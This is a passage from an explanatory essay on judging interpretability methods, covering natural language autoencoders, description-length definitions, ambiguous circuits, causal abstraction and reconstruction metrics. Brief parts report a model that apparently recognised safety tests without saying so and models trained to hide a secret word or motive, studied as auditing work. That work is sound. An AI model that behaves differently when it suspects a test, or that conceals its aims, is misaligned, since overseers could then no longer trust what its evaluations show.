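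One result suggested that the score is related to whether a description's claims are true. When the researchers deleted single claims from a description, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one, and removing a related false claim worsened it more than removing an unrelated false one. Both patterns were noisy, and the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any one claim.

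### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld think that these deletions measure closeness to the activation rather than truth. They distinguish the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that says what the activation does. In their example, a description says that the state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region of activation space. If so, someone could delete the second half, or replace it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only as far as the edit moved the reconstructed vector. True claims about a text usually land nearer to the activation than false ones, and related falsehoods land nearer than unrelated ones, which is the order Anthropic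 found. The experiment deleted only claims about the text, so it did not test any claim about what the model was doing.

This argument doesn't show that the second halves are usually false, only that the score gives no reason to believe them. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves a related point. Suppose someone takes a finished autoencoder, swaps the words "Texas" and "rhyme" in everything the verbalizer writes, and swaps them back just before the reconstructor reads it. If σ stands for the swap, AV for the verbalizer and AR for the reconstructor, then

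(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV.

The swap leaves every reconstruction and the FVE unchanged, but a person reading the intermediate text would find "rhyme" wherever the activation represents Texas. Even a perfect FVE therefore cannot guarantee that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean. Such a swap could also pass Anthropic's paraphrasing test, since a reworded sentence about rhyme is still about rhyme. The warm start makes such a complete swap unlikely in practice, and Denamganaï says the proof does not rule out a correlation between FVE and usefulness among the autoencoders that people actually train.

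Denamganaï therefore also measured usefulness directly, using released autoencoders for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a language model wrote a short true account, then made false versions by changing one or two claims, such as "trademark" to "copyright". A second language model read the autoencoder's description and tried to pick out the true account. On a scale where 0% is its score with mismatched descriptions and 100% is a perfect ranking, the second model scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. When it read the conversation itself, it scored between 92% and 100%. The descriptions were much better for telling which conversation an activation came from, as one would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument.

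### An autoencoder that started from false statements

As evidence that this can happen in real training, Denamganaï cites a 2026 experiment by Zhang and Turner. They used Anthropic's code to train two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the warm start. Claude wrote its usual guesses for the first, but for the second it was told to make every statement false. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

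After the warm start, the autoencoder with the false start had a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary autoencoder. By the end of reinforcement learning, the figures were 0.68 and 0.70. Another Claude model then graded the claims that each autoencoder made about 1,000 new texts, counting a claim as plausible if it was true of the text. Over training, the share of plausible claims rose only from 0.08% to 0.7% in the autoencoder with the false start, and fell from 21% to 7.6% in the ordinary one.

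Text that was almost entirely false probably rebuilt activations so well partly because Claude kept quoting the last word of each passage correctly, even when it invented everything else. The last snippet of a description, which deals with that word, accounts for most of the reconstruction. When Zhang and Turner trained another autoencoder on last snippets alone, it reached 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the subject of the text in ways that the reconstructor could learn to decode.

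Training did remove some kinds of nonsense. When Claude's guesses all ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 steps because it took up space and was the same for every activation. Reinforcement learning can remove statements that carry no information, but a false statement can still carry a lot of information if it varies with the input.

Qwen2.5-7B is small, and Zhang and Turner's training set was a fifth the size of the one Anthropic used for the same model. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims are far more accurate, so the 99.3% figure is a poor guide to how often descriptions of a frontier model are wrong. But the Opus autoencoder has a lower FVE (0.61) than either of Zhang and Turner's, so FVE does not reliably track accuracy across autoencoders.

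### Where true statements come from

A true description can also mislead if the information in it didn't come from the model's processing. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two older methods in which one language model answers questions about another's activations. A typical question was which currency a country uses, with activations taken from a text that mentioned the country. On six such tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, the better method averaged 64% correct, and so did the same model when it was given the text and the question without the activations.

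Li and colleagues found two shortcuts that could explain this. First, a verbalizer can reconstruct the input text from the activations and answer from that text. A separate model could recover much of the text from activations, and answering from the recovered text worked about as well as the better method on most tasks. Second, a verbalizer can answer from its own knowledge. When the researchers used a verbalizer that had knowledge the target model lacked, its answers reflected that knowledge instead of the target model's.

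Natural language autoencoders are less exposed to the second shortcut because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model. But the verbalizer is still a full language model that can infer things the activation doesn't contain, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. They also saw it sometimes quote the input word for word, though its limit of about 500 tokens prevents it from copying long texts in full.

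Some newer evidence suggests that the descriptions do more than repeat the input. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to guess the native language of people who had written essays in English, the age group of bloggers, and the period in which books were written. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. Its activations held information that it didn't use when asked directly, and the verbalizer's descriptions included some of it. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, was much more accurate from the text alone, so the text contained more clues than Qwen3-8B used.

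Safety researchers would most like to know why a model gave an answer, but the descriptions are bad at explaining this. Denamganaï tested whether they revealed that a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A linear probe, a weighted sum of the activation's entries, could detect the hint's influence, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on a similar test stopped improving early in training, and suggested that activations may contain little information of this kind. For the two models Denamganaï studied, the probe result suggests instead that the information was present and the verbalizer left it out.

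Bazzani and Mossing also found that descriptions could become less useful during training even as their score improved. After the first 100 steps, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about the period of a book and the methods behind answers to mathematics problems. Adding a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones at the very end of training made checkable claims substantially more accurate, but using that reward throughout training led the verbalizer to produce vague descriptions.

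### Themes, interventions and outside evidence

Anthropic doesn't recommend taking the descriptions at face value. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its public announcement of the method, says Anthropic's researchers read for themes instead of single claims and try to confirm what they find by other means.

Reading descriptions for themes has some support, since claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. But this filters out random errors better than systematic ones, because the same verbalizer writes all of the descriptions and would repeat any bias it picked up from the warm start.

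Interventions are a stronger check. When Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the line break suggested that it planned to end the next line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. When they added enough of it, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and about half the time it used "mouse" or "house" instead. In another case, the model was asked for an odd number, but its system prompt rewarded even ones. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and steering in the same way made the model choose odd numbers more often. This result is more convincing because the edit did not name the answer.

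Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments connect the activation to the model's choice, as the Sacramento swap did for Texas, but deny that this confirms the whole description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the activation in the second case a belief about what the model's choice would earn, but a representation of the instructions, or a leaning towards a particular output, might respond to the same steering in the same way. Šekrst and Geld propose routinely editing the clause describing what an activation does, checking whether the reconstruction changes, and, if it does, testing the resulting vector on the model. They would mark as a hypothesis every clause that had not passed this check.

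The most convincing corroboration came from the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. These would have been equally good evidence if the researchers had searched for them on a guess.

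Outside evidence is scarcest for the claims that safety researchers most want to check, and claims about hidden aims may have no such record to be checked against. The descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 often represented a safety test as a test without saying so in its output. Signs of this became more common when the researchers steered the model towards awareness of testing, and tended to become rarer when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation which merely tracked how artificial a prompt looked would behave the same way.

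Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a secret in a model themselves. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained to conceal a secret word with the original models, and recovered the word in most cases by putting the difference between their activations into words. Anthropic's announcement describes a harder test, in which an auditor had to discover the hidden motive behind a model's odd behaviour without seeing its training data. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools but no autoencoder.

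That is a gain of at least 0.09 when measured in the same way as Barez and colleagues' explanation utility, and the task resembles real safety work. But the auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and another language model graded its reports. None of these experiments measured whether people predict or repair a model better with the descriptions than without them. A high FVE shows that the text contains enough information for one trained partner model to locate an activation. Fluent text saves people from having to interpret a feature from examples. But the warm start and the penalty make the text fluent whether or not its claims are true, so fluency can't help people decide which claims to believe.

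## Defining interpretability by length of description

Researchers can compute a natural language autoencoder's reconstruction error without human readers, but the error doesn't depend on whether the text is readable. Other researchers propose measuring readability by length, which also requires no human readers. Under this proposal, the shorter of two equally faithful descriptions of a network is the better interpretation.

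The idea comes from minimum description length, a principle statisticians use to choose between models of the same data. The best model is the one that describes the data in the fewest bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so picking one item from a list of N takes log₂ N bits (3 bits for a list of eight).

### The cost of a rule and its exceptions

A short description can be wrong, so the principle also charges for mistakes. It measures the length of a two-part code:

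total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections,

where the corrections are whatever a reader needs, on top of the explanation, to recover the network's behaviour exactly.

Suppose a small network takes ten bits as input and outputs one bit. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs, so a table of its outputs takes 1,024 bits. Now suppose the network nearly always outputs the parity of the third and seventh input bits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. If the reader already knows that the rule is the parity of some two bits, the explanation only has to specify which two. There are 45 possible pairs, so this takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits.

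Suppose the network breaks this rule on five inputs. There are about nine trillion ways to choose five inputs out of 1,024, so specifying the exceptions takes about 43 bits. The reader also has to know that there are five of them, which could add another ten bits. Without that addition, the rule and its exceptions take about 49 bits, less than a twentieth of the length of the table.

An equally short but false rule does much worse. A rule that named the third and eighth bits instead would fail on about half of the inputs. Listing those exceptions would take about 1,019 bits, which would bring the total back to 1,024.

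### Matching structure and behaviour

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) attempts to turn this principle into a general definition of a good interpretation. Statisticians usually have to trade the two lengths against each other, because their data are noisy and they don't know what produced them. Interpretability researchers have the whole network, so the paper's method is to decide how much error to accept and then look for the shortest explanation within that limit. If errors on 0.5% of inputs were acceptable, the parity rule alone would be enough, at 5.5 bits.

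Their paper uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things combine, but its main idea can be explained with boxes and wires. A diagram of a network shows its parts as boxes and the numbers that pass between them as wires. The diagram gives the network's structure, and the functions that the boxes compute give its behaviour. An interpretation consists of two maps into human terms. One assigns a description to each box, the other assigns a description to each function, and the two have to agree on every box.

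The program TwoStep has two boxes and uses two tables to find the capital of a city's state. The first box turns Dallas into Texas and Oakland into California. The label "finds the state" passes the test because someone who saw only the box's inputs and outputs would describe it the same way, while the label "finds the county" fails. The definition also needs the diagram, because no one could distinguish TwoStep from Lookup by behaviour alone.

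Some useless descriptions would still pass. "A mathematical function" is true of every box. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add a requirement that they call compositional faithfulness: someone who has only the descriptions must be able to rebuild the function of each box. If f is the original function and f* is the rebuilt one, then

d(f, f*) ≤ ε,

where d is a measure of distance and ε is the tolerance. A reader who knows some geography can rebuild TwoStep's first table from "finds the state", and nobody can rebuild it from "a mathematical function". Researchers choose d to suit their purpose. It may cover only ordinary inputs, or also what happens when someone intervenes on the network.

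Gauderis and colleagues say that anyone who can rebuild the parts can also rebuild the whole. This is true if the rebuilt parts are exact, but small errors can grow as they pass through a network. If the first part's output is off by 0.01 and the second part multiplies its input by 100, the final output is off by 1. Keeping the error in each part below some limit therefore doesn't guarantee that the error in the whole network stays below it.

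### Making the diagram shorter

Among the interpretations that pass, the definition prefers the shortest. Measuring the length of an explanation in human terms would require people, so Gauderis and colleagues prove an upper limit that separates what depends on people from what doesn't:

length of explanation ≤ length of wiring + length of all the parts + cost of translating the parts into human terms.

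The first two terms together make up the representation complexity, which researchers can calculate from the diagram alone. The last term, the interpretation complexity, depends on the reader.

Most current methods try to reduce representation complexity. Gauderis and colleagues call this compressive refinement. Researchers redraw the network using simpler parts, while the whole still computes the same function or stays within a set tolerance of it. Their example is a classifier that takes 64 numbers and scores two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire.

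- As a single box, the classifier has 4 × 64 = 256 weights and costs 2,096 bits.
- In the layout its designers gave it, 32 of the inputs pass through a bottleneck of four numbers, which feeds both an animal box and a colour box. The colour box also reads the other 32 inputs. This version costs 1,824 bits.
- In this classifier, the colour box makes no real use of the bottleneck. Removing that connection saves eight weights and a wire, and brings the cost down to 1,744 bits.

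The last diagram is shorter, and it also shows that the classifier recognises animals and colours separately, which the designers' layout hid.

A shorter diagram can still be harder to explain if its parts are strange. Gauderis and colleagues therefore give a parsimony criterion, under which a refinement is an improvement only if

decrease in representation complexity ≥ increase in interpretation complexity.

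Removing the connection saved 80 bits, so it was worthwhile unless the new parts need more than 80 extra bits to explain. Here they are clearly no harder to explain, but in general nobody knows how to measure the added explanation in bits. Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures they expect people to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. They prove that every compressive refinement meets the criterion if parts with shorter codes are never harder to interpret. A critic could question that assumption, and the paper reports no experiments with readers or with trained networks.

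### Questions per decision and bits per token

An earlier measure counts the steps in a decision. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) wanted networks that people could simulate in Lipton's sense. They fitted a decision tree to a network's outputs and measured the tree's average path length, which is the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to reach a decision. Suppose the bank's loan tree needs one question for half of all applications, two for 30% and three for 20%. Its average path length is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7. Wu and colleagues preferred this to the total number of questions in the tree, because a tree may need few questions for most inputs and many more for a few unusual ones.

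They then added the path length to the network's training objective as a penalty. Training requires calculating how a small change in the weights would affect the penalty, which can't be done through a fitted tree, so they trained a second network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights. On a toy problem with a curved boundary between two classes, the penalty produced networks that were both accurate and close to a small tree, which two standard penalties on the size of the weights never did.

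The tree only approximates the network. The essay *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* points out that a person who follows the tree can get a rough idea of why the network made a decision but can't reproduce the decision procedure exactly. A follow-up paper, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019), keeps the tree's accuracy setting fixed so that a network can't get a low penalty just because its tree is a poor copy. This is the same idea as comparing lengths at equal faithfulness.

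Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied description length to sparse autoencoders. They imagined sending a friend the activation for each token. The sender lists the active features and their strengths, and the friend uses the SAE's dictionary of directions to rebuild the activation. If L₀ features are active out of D, and each strength takes B bits, the message takes at most about

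L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits.

In one SAE trained on GPT-2, 65 of 25,000 features were active. With 7 bits for each strength, the message comes to about 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the SAE recovered only 93% of the variance.

Sparsity alone would favour an extreme dictionary with a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one feature would ever be active, but naming it would take a long message. The paper puts the length at 13,993 bits, apparently by multiplying B and log₂ D instead of adding them. Its formula gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than 1,405. The dictionary itself would also be impossibly large, but the formula leaves it out because the sender transmits it only once.

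A less extreme version of the same problem affects real SAEs. Suppose 10% of texts are about Texas, 10% are about law, and the two topics are independent, so 1% of texts are about both. An SAE could learn two features, "Texas" and "law", or three, "Texas but not law", "law but not Texas" and "Texas law". With three features, fewer are always active on average (here 0.19 instead of 0.20), so a sparsity penalty favours them. But describing which features are active takes about 0.95 bits per text with three features and 0.94 with two, so the two features give the shorter description. If 9% of texts were about both topics, three features would take only 0.60 bits and two would still take 0.94, so a separate "Texas law" feature would be worth having.

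Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained SAEs of different widths on images of handwritten digits and compared those with equal reconstruction error. Features in the widest SAE looked like whole digits, and those in the narrowest looked like dots or fragments. The features with the shortest description looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This is encouraging, but the researchers judged the features by eye and did not test whether the strokes helped anyone predict a network's behaviour.

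The definition combines length with a requirement that people can understand each feature separately, so that an explanation of several features is just the explanations of each one put together. Without this requirement, a reader of the GPT-2 dictionary might have to consider over 300 million pairs of features.

### When short descriptions are hard to understand

Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that zipping a file makes it shorter but doesn't obviously help anyone understand it better. Compression is therefore not sufficient for understanding, and there are at least three reasons why a shorter description may not be easier to understand.

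First, length depends on the language. The parity rule took 5.5 bits because the language could describe only the parity of two bits. In a language with only "and", "or" and "not", the same rule becomes "the third and not the seventh, or the seventh and not the third". A language with a one-bit name for this network could describe it in one bit. Translating between two general-purpose languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can exceed the length of a short description. Comparing lengths means little unless the researchers fix the language before they look at the network.

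Readers also differ in what they know. When the bank replaced "missed a payment" with "v17" in its loan tree, the tree did not get longer, but the clerk could not explain it anymore. Gauderis and colleagues would count this as an increase in interpretation complexity, and accept that it depends on the reader's goals, knowledge and ability to compute.

Finally, a short description may take a lot of work to use. "The parity of all ten bits" is a short rule that takes 10 bits to write in a language that can name any subset of the inputs. A decision tree for it has to check all ten bits of every input and contains 1,023 checks in total. Path length is therefore closer to the effort of making a prediction, while description length is closer to the effort of remembering the rule. Gauderis and colleagues mention a newer measure, epiplexity, that accounts for an observer's limited computing power.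 They suggest it might suit people better than standard description length, which assumes that the reader can compute without limit.

Length still has some experimental support as a rough guide. In the apartment-price experiments, people predicted the outputs of a model with two visible weights better than those of a model with eight. But both descriptions were in the same familiar language, so the result doesn't show that people would find a 1,400-bit list of SAE features easier to understand than a 2,000-bit paragraph.

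### Simplicity among other virtues

Scientists also judge explanations by qualities other than brevity. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect these qualities from the philosophy of science and call them explanatory virtues, which make an explanation more likely to be true. They distinguish three ways to measure simplicity, one of these virtues: the number of things that must exist for the explanation to be true (parsimony), its length in bits (conciseness), and the length of the shortest program that could generate it (complexity).

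These measures can rank SAEs differently. When texts about Texas are nearly always about law as well, the SAE with two features is more parsimonious, but the one with three is more concise. Applying the rule "prefer the simplest explanation" therefore requires choosing a measure first.

Other virtues concern how an explanation relates to evidence. Accuracy is how probable the explanation makes the data it was based on, and fruitfulness is how probable it makes data obtained later. A unifying explanation connects many observations instead of accounting for each separately. A list of five exceptions is perfectly accurate, but it doesn't connect the exceptions or help predict a sixth.

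Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be hard to vary, an idea they take from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation E has this virtue if no small edit would increase

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E.

If both terms are in bits, this is the two-part code with its sign reversed, since the less probable an explanation makes the data, the longer the corrections must be. An explanation is hard to vary when no small change to it would shorten the total. The parity rule meets this test, because changing either of its two bits would add nearly a thousand bits of corrections. But the test compares an explanation only with slight variations of it, so a completely different explanation might do just as well.

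### Two accounts of the same networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi were partly responding to a case in which researchers had published two different explanations of the same kind of network. The networks had one hidden layer and learned to combine elements of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third. For example, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects form a group, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the 120. The network is given two rearrangements and has to output the one that results from combining them.

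*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and looks for the rearrangement that matches the product. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander and colleagues, 2023) proposed a process closer to elimination, in which each neuron is associated with a set of rearrangements, such as all those that move the first object to the third place. The neuron's activation is near zero when the right answer is in the set. Otherwise, the neuron can become active and raise the scores of answers outside the set.

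*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both papers had correctly described individual neurons but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. The matrices shuffle a small fixed set of vectors, and each neuron corresponds to one pair from that set. A neuron's input weights have this structure exactly when they have both properties described in the earlier papers.

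The new account also explained why networks learned one family of four-by-four matrices much more often than another, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues because the two seemed equally complex. The smallest set of vectors has five members for the first family and ten for the second, so a complete circuit needs 25 and 100 neurons respectively.

To compare the accounts more strictly, Wu and colleagues used them to construct compact proofs, which guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. They tested 100 networks. Proofs based on their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, but guaranteed nothing for about half. Proofs based on the elimination account guaranteed nothing for any network, though this is limited evidence against the account because the way the researchers translated it into a proof may have been too pessimistic. They also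 repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to support the elimination account, this time on a network for which it could not be right. The results still appeared to support it, so those interventions were weak evidence for the account.

Wu and colleagues inspected 100 networks and found that 45 departed from the researchers' explanation in one of two ways. The networks had the same design and task and differed only in their random starting weights. An explanation that is right for one network may therefore be wrong for another that gives the same answers.

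### Thousands of circuits for one tiny network

The dispute over groups ended with a more detailed account that incorporated both earlier ones. Sometimes no such account is available, because many incompatible explanations pass every test equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to check nearly every possible explanation.

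One of the networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. Another checks separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". Méloux and colleagues wanted to know which of these the network used, and where in the network.

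The researchers first listed every part of the network that could compute XOR perfectly with everything else removed. They found 85 such circuits. On average, about 536 different logic-gate interpretations were consistent with each circuit's activations, for a total of over 45,000. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's variables when intervened on. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

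Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts probably overstate the problem for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few chances to expose a wrong interpretation. Also, a circuit that works after researchers remove the rest of the network may not be the one the network normally relies on. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to large models, but they say anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

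Choosing the shortest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, because simplicity could not single out one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues ask whether a single extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account. It often seems not to be when accounts are compared by description length. Gauderis and colleagues treat a length of L bits as equivalent to a prior probability of 2⁻ᴸ, so an explanation one bit shorter starts out only twice as probable.

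Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each network has a single, ideal internal explanation. Even if they are right, the usual tests may not identify it. Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Any of the 85 circuits will do for predicting XOR, but someone who wants to predict what will happen after an engineer changes one neuron needs to know which circuits contain it.

### Maps that can match anything

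The search for neurons that behave like an algorithm's variables is an example of causal abstraction. Researchers choose an algorithm and a map that links its variables to the network's activations. They run the network on two inputs and replace the part of the first run's activations that represents a variable with the same part from the second run. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps that change the network's output as expected from the algorithm. Swapping California for Texas in the Dallas example was a similar test.

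Most researchers allow only linear maps, in which a variable corresponds to certain directions in the activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and some features seem to be represented non-linearly. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs always give different activations, that every layer can lead to every output, and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.

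Roughly, this happens because a powerful enough map can carry out the algorithm itself. If every input produces a distinct activation, the map can identify the input, compute what the algorithm would do, and output an activation that makes the rest of the network give that answer. The swaps then succeed without providing any evidence about how the network normally computes.

Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can also be learned in practice. They gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. With non-linear maps, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models with random weights, at every size they tried. Among fully trained models, the match was less accurate for the two smallest, which had not learned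 the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's ability to do the task.

The match depended on the particular names the researchers used when fitting the map, and it failed when the test sentences used new ones. Another algorithm, for a task about comparing numbers, never did better than about 50%, even with a non-linear map. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but researchers may be unable to find it.

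### Limiting the map

A definition based on length therefore has to count the map as well:

total length = explanation + map + corrections.

An interpretation with a three-word label is still long if connecting the label to the activations takes a large neural network. Gauderis and colleagues' definition accounts for this in its interpretation complexity term, which nobody can yet measure.

Counting the bits in a map's description may not be enough, so the definition should also limit how much the map can compute. For example, "Try every input until one gives this activation, then run the algorithm on it" is a short description of a map, but it would take far too long to carry out on a language model. Allowing only linear maps limits the computation, but misses any feature that the network represents in another way. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps only where researchers have reason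 to believe that the features are linear. They also saw linear maps occasionally score higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of the task.

The map should also work on kinds of input the researchers did not use to fit it, such as new names, and the same fitting procedure should fail on an untrained network. Both checks would have shown that the perfect scores on random weights were misleading. Méloux and colleagues add that an explanation should account for the parts of the network it leaves out, since a circuit that works in isolation may be one of many that do.

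Even with these limits, several descriptions of about the same length may pass every test, and a safety claim should then hold under all of them. For example, one description might be that a network checks whether a user is authorised before it releases a file, and another that it checks whether the request looks like the authorised requests in its training data. Both may fit every test so far, but only the first would justify relying on the network to refuse a good forgery.

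## Measuring the average gap between description and network

Gauderis and colleagues allow a good description to differ from the network by up to some tolerance ε. The tolerance means little until researchers choose whether to compare activations, predictions or responses to interventions, because a description may match the network well on one of these and badly on another. The usual measures are averages over many inputs.

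### Error in the activations

The simplest measure compares an activation x with its reconstruction x̂. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, use the normalized mean squared error,

nMSE = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x‖²,

where E is an average over inputs. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one that is always zero. It can look much better than the fraction of variance explained, which gives no credit for the part of the activation that is the same for every input. Suppose activations have an average squared length of 100, with 80 coming from their shared mean and 20 from variation between inputs. An SAE with an average squared error of 10 has an nMSE of 0.1, but it explains only half of the variance.

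The table shows errors that Ameisen and colleagues reported for their largest cross-layer transcoders, and that Der and colleagues reported for an ordinary SAE.

| Network | Method | Normalized error | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | Transcoder, 10 million features | 0.115 | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Transcoder, 30 million features | 0.217 | 235 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SAE, 32,768 features | 0.162 | 128 |

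The SAE's task was easier, since an SAE only reconstructs its input activation, while a transcoder has to predict an MLP's output. The two transcoders are easier to compare with each other. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had three times as many features and used more of them on each token, yet its error was almost twice as large. A low error on a small research model is therefore a poor guide to the error the same method will have on a more capable model.

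The error also depends on the kind of input. When Der and colleagues gave their SAE the average activation over a whole conversation turn instead of a single token's activation, its error rose from 0.162 to 0.355. An SAE they trained on such averages had an error of 1.799 on single tokens, which is worse than always outputting zero.

Reconstruction error weights every direction in an activation equally. A large error may not affect the output if later layers don't use the direction it lies in, while a small error in another direction may change the answer. To measure an error's effect, researchers have to run the rest of the network on the reconstruction.

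### Loss recovered

Researchers measure this gap by replacing the original activation with its reconstruction and checking how much worse the network predicts text. The network's prediction loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the actual next token. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%, and a loss of 3.35 to about 3.5%.

Many papers turn the rise in loss into a score called loss recovered:

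loss recovered = (L_zero − L_spliced) / (L_zero − L_original),

where L_zero is the loss when researchers set the layer's whole activation to zero. Take an invented network with an original loss of 3.0, a spliced loss of 3.35 and a loss of 10.0 with the layer zeroed. The SAE recovers (10.0 − 3.35) / (10.0 − 3.0) = 6.65 / 7.0, or 95%.

This score makes the SAE look nearly complete because the baseline is a badly damaged network. A loss of 10.0 is what the network would get by assigning equal probability to about 22,000 tokens, and almost any reconstruction does better. Suppose that replacing the activation with its mean, instead of zero, gives a loss of 5.0. Measured from this baseline, the same SAE recovers 1.65 / 2.0, or 82.5%, although its reconstructions and its effect on the network haven't changed.

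A better way to judge the damage is to ask how much training it undoes. Language models improve slowly as developers spend more computing power (compute) on training them. If loss falls in proportion to compute to the power −0.05, the spliced network performs like one trained with a fraction

(3.35 / 3.0)^(−1/0.05) = 1.117^(−20) ≈ 0.11

of the original compute. An SAE that recovers 95% of the loss has thrown away the benefit of 89% of the training compute. The conversion is rough, because researchers have to estimate how loss depends on compute for the network in question, but it doesn't depend on an arbitrary baseline. OpenAI used it in 2024 for an SAE with 16 million features. With the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

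The conversion also shows why the same rise in loss is worse for a better model. With the same exponent, a rise from 4.5 to 5.0 leaves a network with the equivalent of 12% of its compute, while a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 leaves it with 0.3%.

Even scores very close to 1 can hide large differences. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports loss recovered between 0.982 and 0.997 for a set of SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. In the invented network, those two scores would correspond to 44% and 87% of the original compute. Increasing the training data a hundredfold, from 5 million tokens to 500 million, raised loss recovered only from 0.995 to 0.997. Over the same range, a score for how well a language model could use the features' labels rose from 0.648 to 0.689, so the features were still changing after loss recovered had almost stopped rising.

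### Comparing full predictions

Loss depends only on the probability given to the token that came next, so a spliced network can match the original's average loss while making different predictions. Suppose each of two prompts has only two possible next tokens. The original network gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 on the first prompt and 0.4 on the second, while the spliced network gives it 0.4 on the first and 0.8 on the second. Their average losses are identical, but the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares all the probabilities, is about 0.33 for the first prompt and 0.38 for the second.

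KL divergence is therefore the better measure of behavioural faithfulness, but it is usually averaged over tokens. A mean of 0.02 could come from a slight change on every token, or from a divergence of 2 on one token in a hundred and none on the rest. A divergence of 2 is a drastic change, and a safety researcher would want to know which tokens it affected.

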